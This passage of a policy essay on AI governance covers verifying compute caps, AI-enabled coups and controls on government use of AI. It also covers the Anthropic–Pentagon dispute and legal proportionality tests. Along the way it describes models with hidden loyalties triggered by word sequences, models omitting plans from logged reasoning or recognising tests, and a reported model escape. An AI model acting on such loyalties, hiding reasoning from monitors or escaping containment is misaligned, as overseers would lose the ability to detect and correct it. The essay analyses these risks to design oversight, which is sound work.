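| Security built into new chips | 3–5 years, then more than a year to replace old chips |

The years count from when someone seriously funds the work, so they did not necessarily start in 2024. The methods that are ready soonest also depend most on letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to accept more intrusion than one that had already invested in sensors and secure chips.

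### Small runs, hidden sites and secret research

Baker and colleagues find that each of six approaches (chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But they point out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a determined cheat will look for that part. If a country's declared data centres were well monitored, a government intent on cheating would use undeclared ones.

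Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is likely to fail first at detecting hidden capacity. Their figure of 10,000 chips applies to sites that aren't hidden. They can't rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, perhaps underground or inside a factory. The 32,000 chips for a 10²⁶ run fall within that range, so satellites alone can't verify even this fairly high limit against a serious adversary. Their analysis relies on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

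Tracking new chips would gradually reduce the problem. If every chip made after the agreement enters the register, hidden sites can use only old chips, which wear out and fall behind newer ones. A country might trust the system more in its fifth year than in its first, unless better algorithms have by then made it possible to train dangerous models on the old chips.

A cheater can also split a training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that centres of around 5,000 chips each could train a model together without any one looking large enough to matter. Inspectors would then have to treat all the chips in a country as one pool, or all the chips in the world if several countries might be cooperating. Random sampling works for such a pool, but only if the chips are registered.

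Secret research is even harder to rule out, because it leaves so little to inspect. Carlsmith observes that the United States might become confident that China isn't building new data centres but remain unsure whether a state laboratory is working on better algorithms. Such a laboratory could use any computing power the monitors had missed, and each improvement in algorithms would make those hidden chips more useful.

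### Approving a rival's next model

Counting chips and computation is enough to verify a cap. If the agreement also lets countries build stronger models once they can show that the models are safe, someone also has to judge the evidence. Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to cooperation between rivals.

An approval process meant to make AI progress safer could help countries that cheat on an agreement catch up. Suppose American developers submit a safety case for Heron's successor to an international body. Some of the experts who read it come from China or might secretly work for it, so the American government would have to assume that China had learned the developers' methods. China could then use them openly if the agreement collapsed, or in a hidden project while it lasted.

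Carlsmith considers several solutions besides a complete stop. The countries could share their methods freely, but the leading country would lose its advantage and have no fallback if the agreement failed. Or they could look for neutral experts, but it is hard to think of a country that has the necessary skills and that both sides would trust.

Some chips offer a partial answer because they can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the owner can't read. Both sides could agree on a test, run it on the model inside this sealed area, and release only the result. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined government. The method would work best for checking whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen. It would provide much weaker evidence that a model is well aligned, because a good result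 may only mean that the model recognised the test. Training records would be better evidence of alignment, but they also contain the secrets that each side wants to protect.

An AI inspector could in principle read those records, report whether the safety case holds, and then be deleted. But both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and they would be relying on it because they couldn't yet be sure which AI systems to trust.

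Verification therefore substitutes much better for central development when the rule limits a quantity than when it requires a judgement about safety. A cap that both sides raise or lower on an agreed schedule avoids most of the problem. But the schedule can't reflect what a particular new model turns out to be like, and each change to it would need a new negotiation.

### When the monitoring is itself dangerous

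A system strict enough to find every secret training run might also help a government control its citizens. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that whoever operated it could use it to lock in power permanently, and that this may be a greater danger than the one the system was meant to prevent.

AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium without invading people's privacy. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so checking how people use them means looking into the affairs of everyone who relies on them. Shavit hoped for a device that would detect only the dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy. thedavidsj, who claims a leading role in advising the American government on chip exports, spent months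 looking for one and concluded that it probably doesn't exist. He still accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers.

The designers of verification systems have tried to meet this objection. Shavit leaves out personal computers altogether, because policing them would be ethically unacceptable. Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes nearly everyone except large companies and governments. They also want:

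- equipment that protects secrets, so that inspectors learn whether a rule was broken but not what the model or its data contain;
- open designs for the security hardware, so that each side can look for hidden functions;
- approval by several parties before anyone uses the system to shut chips down.

The limit on scale is the strongest of these protections but also the most likely to weaken. At 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors deal with a few dozen organisations at most. If governments cut the threshold to a third each year as algorithms improve, it will reach 10²⁴ in about four years. Inspectors would then have to account for groups of 320 chips, which many universities and ordinary firms could own. An agreement could guard against this by expiring after a few years, so that any extension to smaller computers would need a new public decision.

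The methods also differ in how easily officials could abuse them. A current probe can't reveal what anybody wrote to a chatbot, but a device that copies a chip's memory might, because the same chips that train models also answer people's questions. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only with a regularly renewed licence. Such licences would enforce an agreement very effectively, but they would also let whoever issued them switch off the computers of a newspaper or a political opponent. Requiring both the US and Chinese governments to approve every shutdown would make that harder, though either could still abuse the system at home if the other didn't care.

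thedavidsj is right that no existing device can pick out dangerous training and ignore everything else. For a high cap that lasts only a few years, it may not matter much, since inspections, power sensors and network limits can check large data centres without reading anyone's messages. The objection is far stronger against a permanent ban at a low threshold, which would need the most intrusive methods and apply them to the most people.

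## Overseeing how governments and AI companies use the strongest models

Even a monitoring system that accounted for every large group of chips wouldn't show what its own operators did with their AI. A government could use a model like Heron to concentrate power even if the model had no hidden aims, criminals couldn't reach it, and no rival's launch had cut its tests short. For example, a president could order thousands of copies to list his opponents, find grounds to prosecute each of them, and write a legal case for postponing the next election, and Heron would do all of it competently.

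Controls at earlier stages do little to reduce this danger. A cap on training still lets the president use every model below the cap, and keeping a model from the public makes his access more exclusive. Preventing misalignment could even help him, because people sometimes refuse orders that an obedient model would carry out. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

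### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. All three assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The evidence consists of scenarios, since nobody has yet staged a coup this way.

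A leader could seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some robots may follow it. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

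Another route is to give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive could order obedient internal models to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into later ones until a model with that loyalty ran military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

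The last route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. An AI company executive or a senior government official might demand a model without safeguards or monitoring and use it to hack into the army's systems or plan a takeover. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, few people would be left to notice.

| Route | Stage where an authority can stop it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
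| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Use | Rules on whose orders the systems accept, set before a government deploys them |
| Hidden loyalty | Training, and internal use of the models that help with it | Audits of training records and code |
| Exclusive access | Internal use and release | Disclosure of what internal models can do, and access for several independent bodies |

Davidson and colleagues would give different people access to different AI abilities, to address the apparent conflict between sharing access and preventing misuse. Everyone would normally get strategic advice, while hacking abilities would go first to people who protect critical systems. Weapons design would stay restricted, and several government bodies would supervise it. Giving a dangerous ability to five vetted groups instead of one makes a coup much harder and helps criminals only a little.

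### Looking for hidden loyalties in training

Controls on use can't reliably catch a hidden loyalty, because the model may behave perfectly until whoever it secretly serves needs it. Suppose Heron acts on that loyalty only when it reads a particular sequence of eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10³² such sequences, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about three million billion years. But if somebody used examples to train Heron to respond to the sequence, those examples are in the training data, where an auditor has some chance of finding them.

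Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. Companies would also divide the work among separate teams and have several people review each change. After training, they would store a hash of the weights in several safe places. If the weights later stopped matching that hash, somebody had altered the model, but a match couldn't rule out a loyalty introduced before the hash was made.

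The auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and an AI that helps with the audit may itself have the loyalty the audit is meant to detect. Auditing is easier when several developers have similar ability, because one company's model can check another's.

An authority needs information about training for these audits, but not the power to license training runs. The White House accord of September is a possible starting point. The six companies that signed it agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their new internal controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditors would need a broader task than checking those controls to find out whom a model serves.

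### Controls on government use, and how they fail

Forethought points out that a company hosting a model can't easily monitor a government customer for misuse, because government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data. Most of the controls therefore have to operate inside government.

*Logging* rules would require agencies to record what they ask AI systems to do and what the systems do in response. Forethought wants the law to treat these logs as federal records and software to report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. It argues that AI is easier to audit than human staff because models write out their reasoning. But models can learn to leave incriminating plans out of that reasoning. Logging also fails if the agency under suspicion controls the logs, or if secrecy rules keep everyone else from reading them.

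*Approval by several people* would prevent one commander from directing a large force of machines alone. An army could keep its ordinary chain of command, so that a general can command most of the machines only through human subordinates. Or it could require several senior officials to approve an order, and perhaps let a court veto it.

Suppose three officials must approve any use of armed robots inside the country, and each has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, independently of the others. The chance that all three approve is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the president can replace anyone who refuses, he will find a willing official after five candidates on average, and fill all three posts after about fifteen. Protecting the officials from dismissal is therefore at least as important as requiring a third signature.

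*Rules for military and police systems* could limit how much autonomous force one person commands, or restrict where weapons work. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that each should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. In the United States, autonomous weapons are currently subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. A statute would last longer, though lawmakers might weaken it with exceptions for emergencies, when a coup is most likely. Off-switches also carry a risk, because a plotter who controlled them could disable the forces that might resist a coup.

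US agencies can buy from commercial brokers personal data that they might otherwise need a court's permission to collect. AI makes it practical to search everyone's data, even without robots or superhuman abilities. Forethought proposes closing the loophole that allows these purchases, but the rule would fail if an agency could avoid it by declaring a search a matter of national security.

*Access for legislatures and courts* would give people outside the executive a chance to see abuses. Members of Congress could attach AI rules to the defence and intelligence bills they pass every year. Forethought also wants Congress's audit office to examine AI in national security, whistleblowers in secret programmes to be free to talk to Congress, and lawmakers and judges to use AI more. These measures achieve little if the majority in Congress doesn't want to investigate its own president. The incoming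 Democratic majorities have a stronger motive to investigate, but will still depend on the executive for much of the secret information.

*Models trained to follow the law* would refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official might. It isn't settled which laws they should follow or how sure they must be that an order breaks one. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A leader could have another AI write a plausible legal argument for each order. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting a hidden loyalty into a model, may not be illegal, so they need their own prohibition. A model that refuses too readily gives officials a good excuse to remove the restriction.

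*Several suppliers* would limit what any one corrupt company could do. That protection disappears if they all build on Heron, because whoever had corrupted Heron would control all their products. Even separate suppliers may not be enough. If three companies each provided a third of the robots, one company's robots could seize the capital before the others responded. This is why it matters that the proposed ban on domestic use has an exception for fighting hostile AI systems, although the loyal robots would have to identify the hostile ones.

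### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it that July. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". In its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

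NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei accepted the military's right to make operational decisions but considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

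National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the courts ruled differently because they applied different laws. One law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a federal judge in California ruled on August 27 that this language didn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, 2–1. It held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's reasons didn't matter.

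Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a supply chain risk too. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, but the appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

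Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider its ruling. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A favourable decision may come too late to matter much for existing systems. As of September 11, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI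 workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The dispute shows a weakness in relying on suppliers to restrain a government. Having several suppliers protects the military from one company's hidden loyalty, but it also lets the military replace a company that openly refuses. Yet the department seems to tolerate some limits. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The difference may lie in enforcement, because the court stressed that Anthropic could build its limits into the model. OpenAI's description of its contracts doesn't show how firmly it could enforce them.

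The ruling also creates a problem for law-following AI. A company that trains a model to refuse illegal orders changes how the product works, just as Anthropic did. The company would have a better defence than Anthropic, because the model would still be available for every lawful use. But models make mistakes about the law, and the department could treat possible mistaken refusals as a risk. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring such training in certain government systems, which would also answer the reasonable complaint that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government's army may do.

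### Early access for the government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Forethought writes that the order will give parts of the government privileged access to frontier models, which goes further than the text because developers don't have to take part.

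The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The NSA is part of the department that excluded Anthropic. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order mentions confidentiality and limits on use but doesn't require officials to log what they do with the models or report it to Congress.

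Such requirements might be in the detailed framework, which the administration finished in August but chose not to publish. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material needn't be public (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, although the public couldn't learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a licensing system in practice.

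Thirty days of early access gives the government a fairly small advantage with today's models, and the order's stated purpose, to strengthen computer defences, is a good use of it. The developer often has the model to itself for months, so adding the government as a second user could even make access less exclusive. But both answer to few outsiders, and a month's lead would matter far more if AI research sped up sharply. Giving a congressional audit office the same access would reduce the danger without delaying any release.

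### Who oversees the overseer

Any body with enough power to stop a president from misusing AI might misuse that power itself, and so might any body placed above it. It is better for several institutions to each be able to block an abuse, with none able to command the models alone. For example, an agency might operate Heron while an independent office kept its logs, a court approved certain uses, and a bipartisan committee could read the records. Someone plotting an abuse would then have to win over all of them or bypass them without being noticed.

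Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they happened to get the chance. They also think powerful people should favour limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to take over. This last argument is the weakest, because a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company already has a fair idea of who that will be. It weakens further as one developer pulls ahead, which is a good reason to set up these checks early.

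The same principle applies to AI companies. Under the accord, each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The committee could question a chief executive who wanted a model for his private use, but only if it learned of this from staff or records. The government can also check the companies, provided it doesn't want the same private access itself.

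### Limits on use and foreign rivals

Some people object that these limits would leave a democracy weaker than a dictatorship whose machines obey immediately. This is a real concern in war, because if three officials must approve every shot, a missile may arrive before they finish. Forethought accepts that protecting democracy is pointless if the country loses to a rival, and prefers safeguards that do little to reduce military ability or slow adoption.

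Many of the controls would meet that standard. Logs don't delay an order, and limits on domestic use barely restrict an army fighting abroad. Several people can be required to approve changes of strategy or large deployments rather than individual shots. Audits for hidden loyalties would strengthen the military, because a foreign government could plant such loyalties too. Of Anthropic's two limits, the ban on mass surveillance of Americans would rarely help a foreign enemy, but the ban on fully autonomous weapons might, once such weapons became reliable.

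Refusal in combat is the hardest case. A model that mistakes a lawful order for an unlawful one could get soldiers killed, so commanders have good reason to distrust it. The military could test for such mistakes before deployment and let a human take over when the model refuses. Human takeover would preserve most of the protection against a coup, since a plotter would again need people willing to carry out his orders, but it would be much less useful in a war fought faster than people can react.

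## Legal tests of whether a less restrictive measure would do

A company that is barred from training Heron without a licence, or from publishing Heron's weights, can ask a court to strike down the rule. Even a rule that makes people safer may fail if the judges think a milder one would have worked about as well. Under the earlier test, a stage is required if every alternative leaves too much risk, but judges usually compare the alternatives with the measure that lawmakers chose.

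### Proportionality in Canada and the European Union

Canadian courts use a test from the 1986 case of David Oakes, whom police had caught with a small amount of hashish oil. Under the drug law of the time, a court had to presume that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it, unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court held that this violated the presumption of innocence, and then considered whether the government could justify the violation. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* sets out the steps:

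1. The aim must be "pressing and substantial", which means important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. The measure must have a rational connection to the aim.
3. It must limit the right no more than is reasonably necessary.
4. Its benefits must outweigh its harmful effects.

The test applies only after a court has found that a law limits a right in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government must then prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The second step is usually easy, because the government only has to show that the measure may reasonably be expected to help. The law in Oakes's case failed this step because possessing a drug has no rational connection to trafficking in it (Beaudoin, 2023, *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)*). The fourth step rarely decides a case by itself. The department counts only one Supreme Court case, from 2016, in which a law passed the first three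 steps and failed the last.

Under the third step, the government must show that no milder measure would achieve its aim "in a real and substantial manner". It doesn't have to accept a milder measure that falls short of this standard, but a milder measure can meet the standard without working exactly as well as the government's own. In a 1998 case about pharmacies, published by the legal database Jusline, Austria's Constitutional Court used a stricter wording that required the alternative to be equally effective.

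Suppose a ban prevents 95 of 100 attacks, a milder rule prevents 93, and a still milder one prevents 60. The mildest rule would hardly count as an alternative in either Canada or Austria. Because of the rule that prevents 93, the ban might well fail the Canadian test, but it would pass under the Austrian wording.

A government could also win by defining its aim as the restriction itself. If the aim of a ban on publishing model weights is "to prevent publication", no milder measure can achieve it. Canadian judges therefore don't accept an aim that merely describes the chosen means.

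The European Union uses much the same steps for its own laws. In *Fedesa and Others* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a ban on giving five hormones to farm animals. It held that such a ban must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, that lawmakers must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and that the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

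Drug makers argued that the hormone ban would create a black market, that information would calm consumers' fears, and that the financial losses were excessive, but they lost on all three points. EU lawmakers had wide discretion over agriculture, so the judges would strike down only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure. They accepted that labelling wouldn't remove the trade barriers caused by different national rules. They also declined to examine the evidence that the hormones were safe, because disagreement among national authorities about the danger was enough for lawmakers to act on. EU judges have since been similarly lenient in other fields that involve complex technical and political choices, and AI would probably be one of those fields.

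### When American judges look for a milder measure

American courts use different tests for different rights. They apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive measure would be at least as effective, lawmakers must use that instead.

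In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court compared control at the source with control at the point of use. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to post sexual material harmful to children without checking visitors' ages. The Court kept the law blocked because the government hadn't shown that filters on home computers would work less well. Filters left adults free to read what they liked and also stopped material from foreign websites, which the law couldn't reach.

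| Test | When it applies | Role of milder alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Oakes test | A law limits a Charter right | The government must show that none would achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner |
| EU proportionality | EU measures, including bans on an economic activity | Lawmakers must choose the least onerous, but often have wide discretion |
| American strict scrutiny | A law restricts speech because of its content | The government must use the least restrictive means that works as well |
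| American intermediate scrutiny | A law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | The law can't be much broader than necessary, but needn't be the mildest available |
| American rational-basis review | Ordinary regulation of business | None |

An American AI company therefore has a strong reason to argue that its work is speech. If the work is only business, the government needs little justification to restrict it.

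### The German Pharmacy Judgment

German law protects the freedom to choose an occupation, so German courts consider whether milder regulation of business would be enough. The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 7, 377 Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually called the Pharmacy Judgment. It is unusually relevant to AI because it includes a rule about which stage of an activity lawmakers must restrict first.

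Karl-Heinz R., a licensed pharmacist since 1940, ran a pharmacy in the Soviet zone of Germany, left in 1955 and took a job at a pharmacy in Bavaria. In July 1956 he applied to open his own in Traunreut, where one pharmacy served about 6,000 people. Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if it was in the public interest and if both it and nearby pharmacies would earn enough to operate properly. Officials refused his application. According to the full judgment, they reasoned that a pharmacy needed at least 7,000 to 8,000 residents, that a second one would cut the first one's sales by 40%, and that pharmacists in financial trouble tended to sell medicines without a prescription and to sell too many narcotics.

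Bavaria told the court that unlimited competition would crowd pharmacies into city centres and leave many unable to afford proper stocks and staff. It added that it had approved 46 new pharmacies in 13 months and refused only six. The pharmacist replied that the danger to the public came from incompetent pharmacists rather than the number of shops, and that professional rules and strict inspections were the right protection.

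The court distinguished three levels of restriction. The AI examples in the last column are only rough counterparts.

| What lawmakers restrict | Example | When they may do it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people practise | Rules on stock and inspections | For any sensible public purpose, if the burden isn't excessive | Rules on containment and monitoring |
| Who may enter, by qualification | Training and examinations | To protect an important public interest, with conditions in proportion to it | A licence for any developer that meets safety conditions |
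| Who may enter, however well qualified | A limit on the number of pharmacies | To prevent a provable or highly probable serious danger to a paramount public interest | A development monopoly |

Lawmakers must use the level that restricts the choice of occupation least. They may move to the next level only if they can show that measures at the previous one would very probably not combat the danger effectively.

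The court was most suspicious of the last level because it shuts out people who have done everything asked of them, and because its real purpose may be to protect existing businesses from competition. The court also rejected the view that judges should leave the choice of level to lawmakers. It reasoned that lawmakers with a free choice would tend to pick the harshest restriction because it is often the most effective.

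Everyone agreed that public health was important enough to justify a restriction. The court had to decide whether free competition endangered it, so it heard experts on Switzerland, where anyone qualified could open a pharmacy. The head of the Swiss public health office described some problems but no danger to health. An international comparison from 1949 had found that free and restricted systems could both work. The judges accepted that Bavaria would get more pharmacies but were not convinced that this would harm public health. They struck down the rule and annulled the refusals.

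A national AI monopoly would be very hard to defend under this rule, since its supporters would have to show that neither safety conditions nor licences for qualified developers would be enough. But if the milder measure fails for an AI model, the failure may be permanent. Germany could safely test whether inspections were enough for pharmacies, because an inspector can close a bad pharmacy after it has harmed a few customers. Later German rulings have let lawmakers rely more on their own forecasts, which makes the 1958 standard less rigid.

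### Code and weights as speech

In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licence rule was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it stopped speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and no binding ruling followed.

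*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the case to AI. Engineers discuss training algorithms and teach them in graduate courses, so the algorithms are probably protected. Weights probably aren't, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read the 1999 opinion as denying object code protection, but the panel left that question open. The comparison is still reasonable, although a company could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts can't be separated from its expressive ones.

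If judges treat weights as speech, a ban on one particular publication is the hardest kind of restriction to defend. When the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, two justices wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and the government lost. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article that claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

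Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to do better. If it covers speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. A rule that regulates how software works, regardless of the ideas the software expresses, may not need those safeguards. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, so the government didn't have to choose the least restrictive measure. The case is probably the closest precedent for a ban on publishing model weights.

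The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in January 2025, when it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok had proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on sharing data. The justices used intermediate scrutiny and deferred to the government's prediction of harm. As of September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote, the Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. The 2026 rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon don't settle that question, because they concerned a supplier's contract terms.

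Restrictions on AI research are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Scher and Mark conclude that keeping researchers from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, even though Scher co-wrote the treaty draft that would ban some AI research. The government would need hard evidence of the danger, and in 2025 Scher and Mark thought it had none.

### Three measures under these tests

**A licence for every large training run** would aim to stop misaligned models from doing harm during development. A less restrictive law would require developers to report each run and meet conditions on containment and monitoring, and would allow runs that break those conditions to be halted. Nobody has yet tried such a law, so the evidence on whether it would work as well as licensing comes from companies' own efforts. OpenAI's model escaped in September after two months of work on isolation. This supports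 licensing, but less strongly because OpenAI hadn't yet taken training off the internet.

On that evidence, a German court applying the 1958 rule would probably reject the licence. A European court would probably uphold it if EU lawmakers adopted it, because scientific disagreement was enough in *Fedesa*. A Canadian court might not apply the Oakes test, since the Charter doesn't protect the freedom to do business as such. A US court would probably uphold the licence if training isn't speech. According to Mark and Scher, the greater difficulty in the United States is that an agency can't create such a licensing system without a new law from Congress, and agencies make rules slowly compared with the pace of AI.

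**A ban on publishing weights** would aim to keep criminals from running a dangerous model without safeguards. A less restrictive rule would allow publication if experts retrained the model on hostile material and still couldn't get serious help from it with an attack. A ban adds little for a model that passes this test. But if a model fails on biological weapons, it is hard to think of a milder measure that works nearly as well, because nobody can recall copies of the weights after publication.

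Courts in all these systems would probably uphold a narrow ban of that kind. The American government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think judges would find this reasoning easier to apply to biological weapons than to loss of control.

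A ban on all large open-weight models would be much harder to defend in court, especially if its aim was to prevent hacking. Criminals could download a foreign model of similar ability within months, so the ban would restrict every American developer but delay criminals for a fairly short time. In *Ashcroft*, the Court favoured filters over the law partly because filters could also block foreign material. Better defences in hospitals would similarly work against attacks that use foreign models.

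**Customer checks for dangerous capabilities** would be meant to keep criminals from using those capabilities while honest specialists keep their access. The less restrictive alternative is to allow anonymous use and suspend accounts for suspicious activity. This probably works much less well, because a suspended user who never had to prove his identity can open another account.

Checks limited to a few dangerous functions are therefore the most likely of the three to survive a legal challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, applying only intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental. Identity checks for every chatbot question would be harder to defend, because they would discourage people from asking about their health or politics. A check based on nationality, like the one in the Commerce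 Department's order of June 2026, might fail even the easy second step of the Oakes test, because nationality is such a weak indicator of whether someone is a criminal.

A court would also count effective customer checks as a less restrictive alternative to licensing training runs for preventing misuse, but not as an alternative to banning the publication of weights.

### Who must prove what when the harm is irreversible

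All these predictions depend on which side loses when there is too little evidence. Under the Pharmacy Judgment, the government loses at the strictest level, because it must show that the danger is provable or highly probable. The government must also prove its case in Canada, and WestlawNext Canada quotes judges who wanted a very high degree of probability, "commensurate with the occasion". But the Department of Justice Canada says that reason and logic may be enough to establish a reasonable fear of harm when the evidence is inconclusive and nobody could produce better evidence.

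When the risk is a catastrophe, the legal outcome can depend heavily on what the government has to prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that publishing Heron's weights would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that delaying publication for a year of testing would forgo 10 units of benefit (invented figures). The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so the delay is worthwhile if the tests would reveal the danger. But if the government had to prove that the catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose the case. It should only have to prove that the risk is about 5%.

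The precautionary principle supports acting on such a risk. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Some supporters go further and want whoever introduces a new technology to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger version forbids everything, including regulation. Delaying a model might delay a medicine, and nobody can prove the delay is safe either. He still accepts special precautions against catastrophes. Another weakness is that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any restriction. If Heron's critics put the damage at a million units, a 0.001% chance is enough to justify the year's delay, and no court could distinguish that chance from zero.

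EU judges try to avoid this by letting lawmakers act before a danger is certain, but not when it is purely hypothetical. The hormone ban shows how much a required risk assessment can matter. EU judges upheld the ban in *Fedesa*, but in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against it because the EU hadn't based it on a proper risk assessment.

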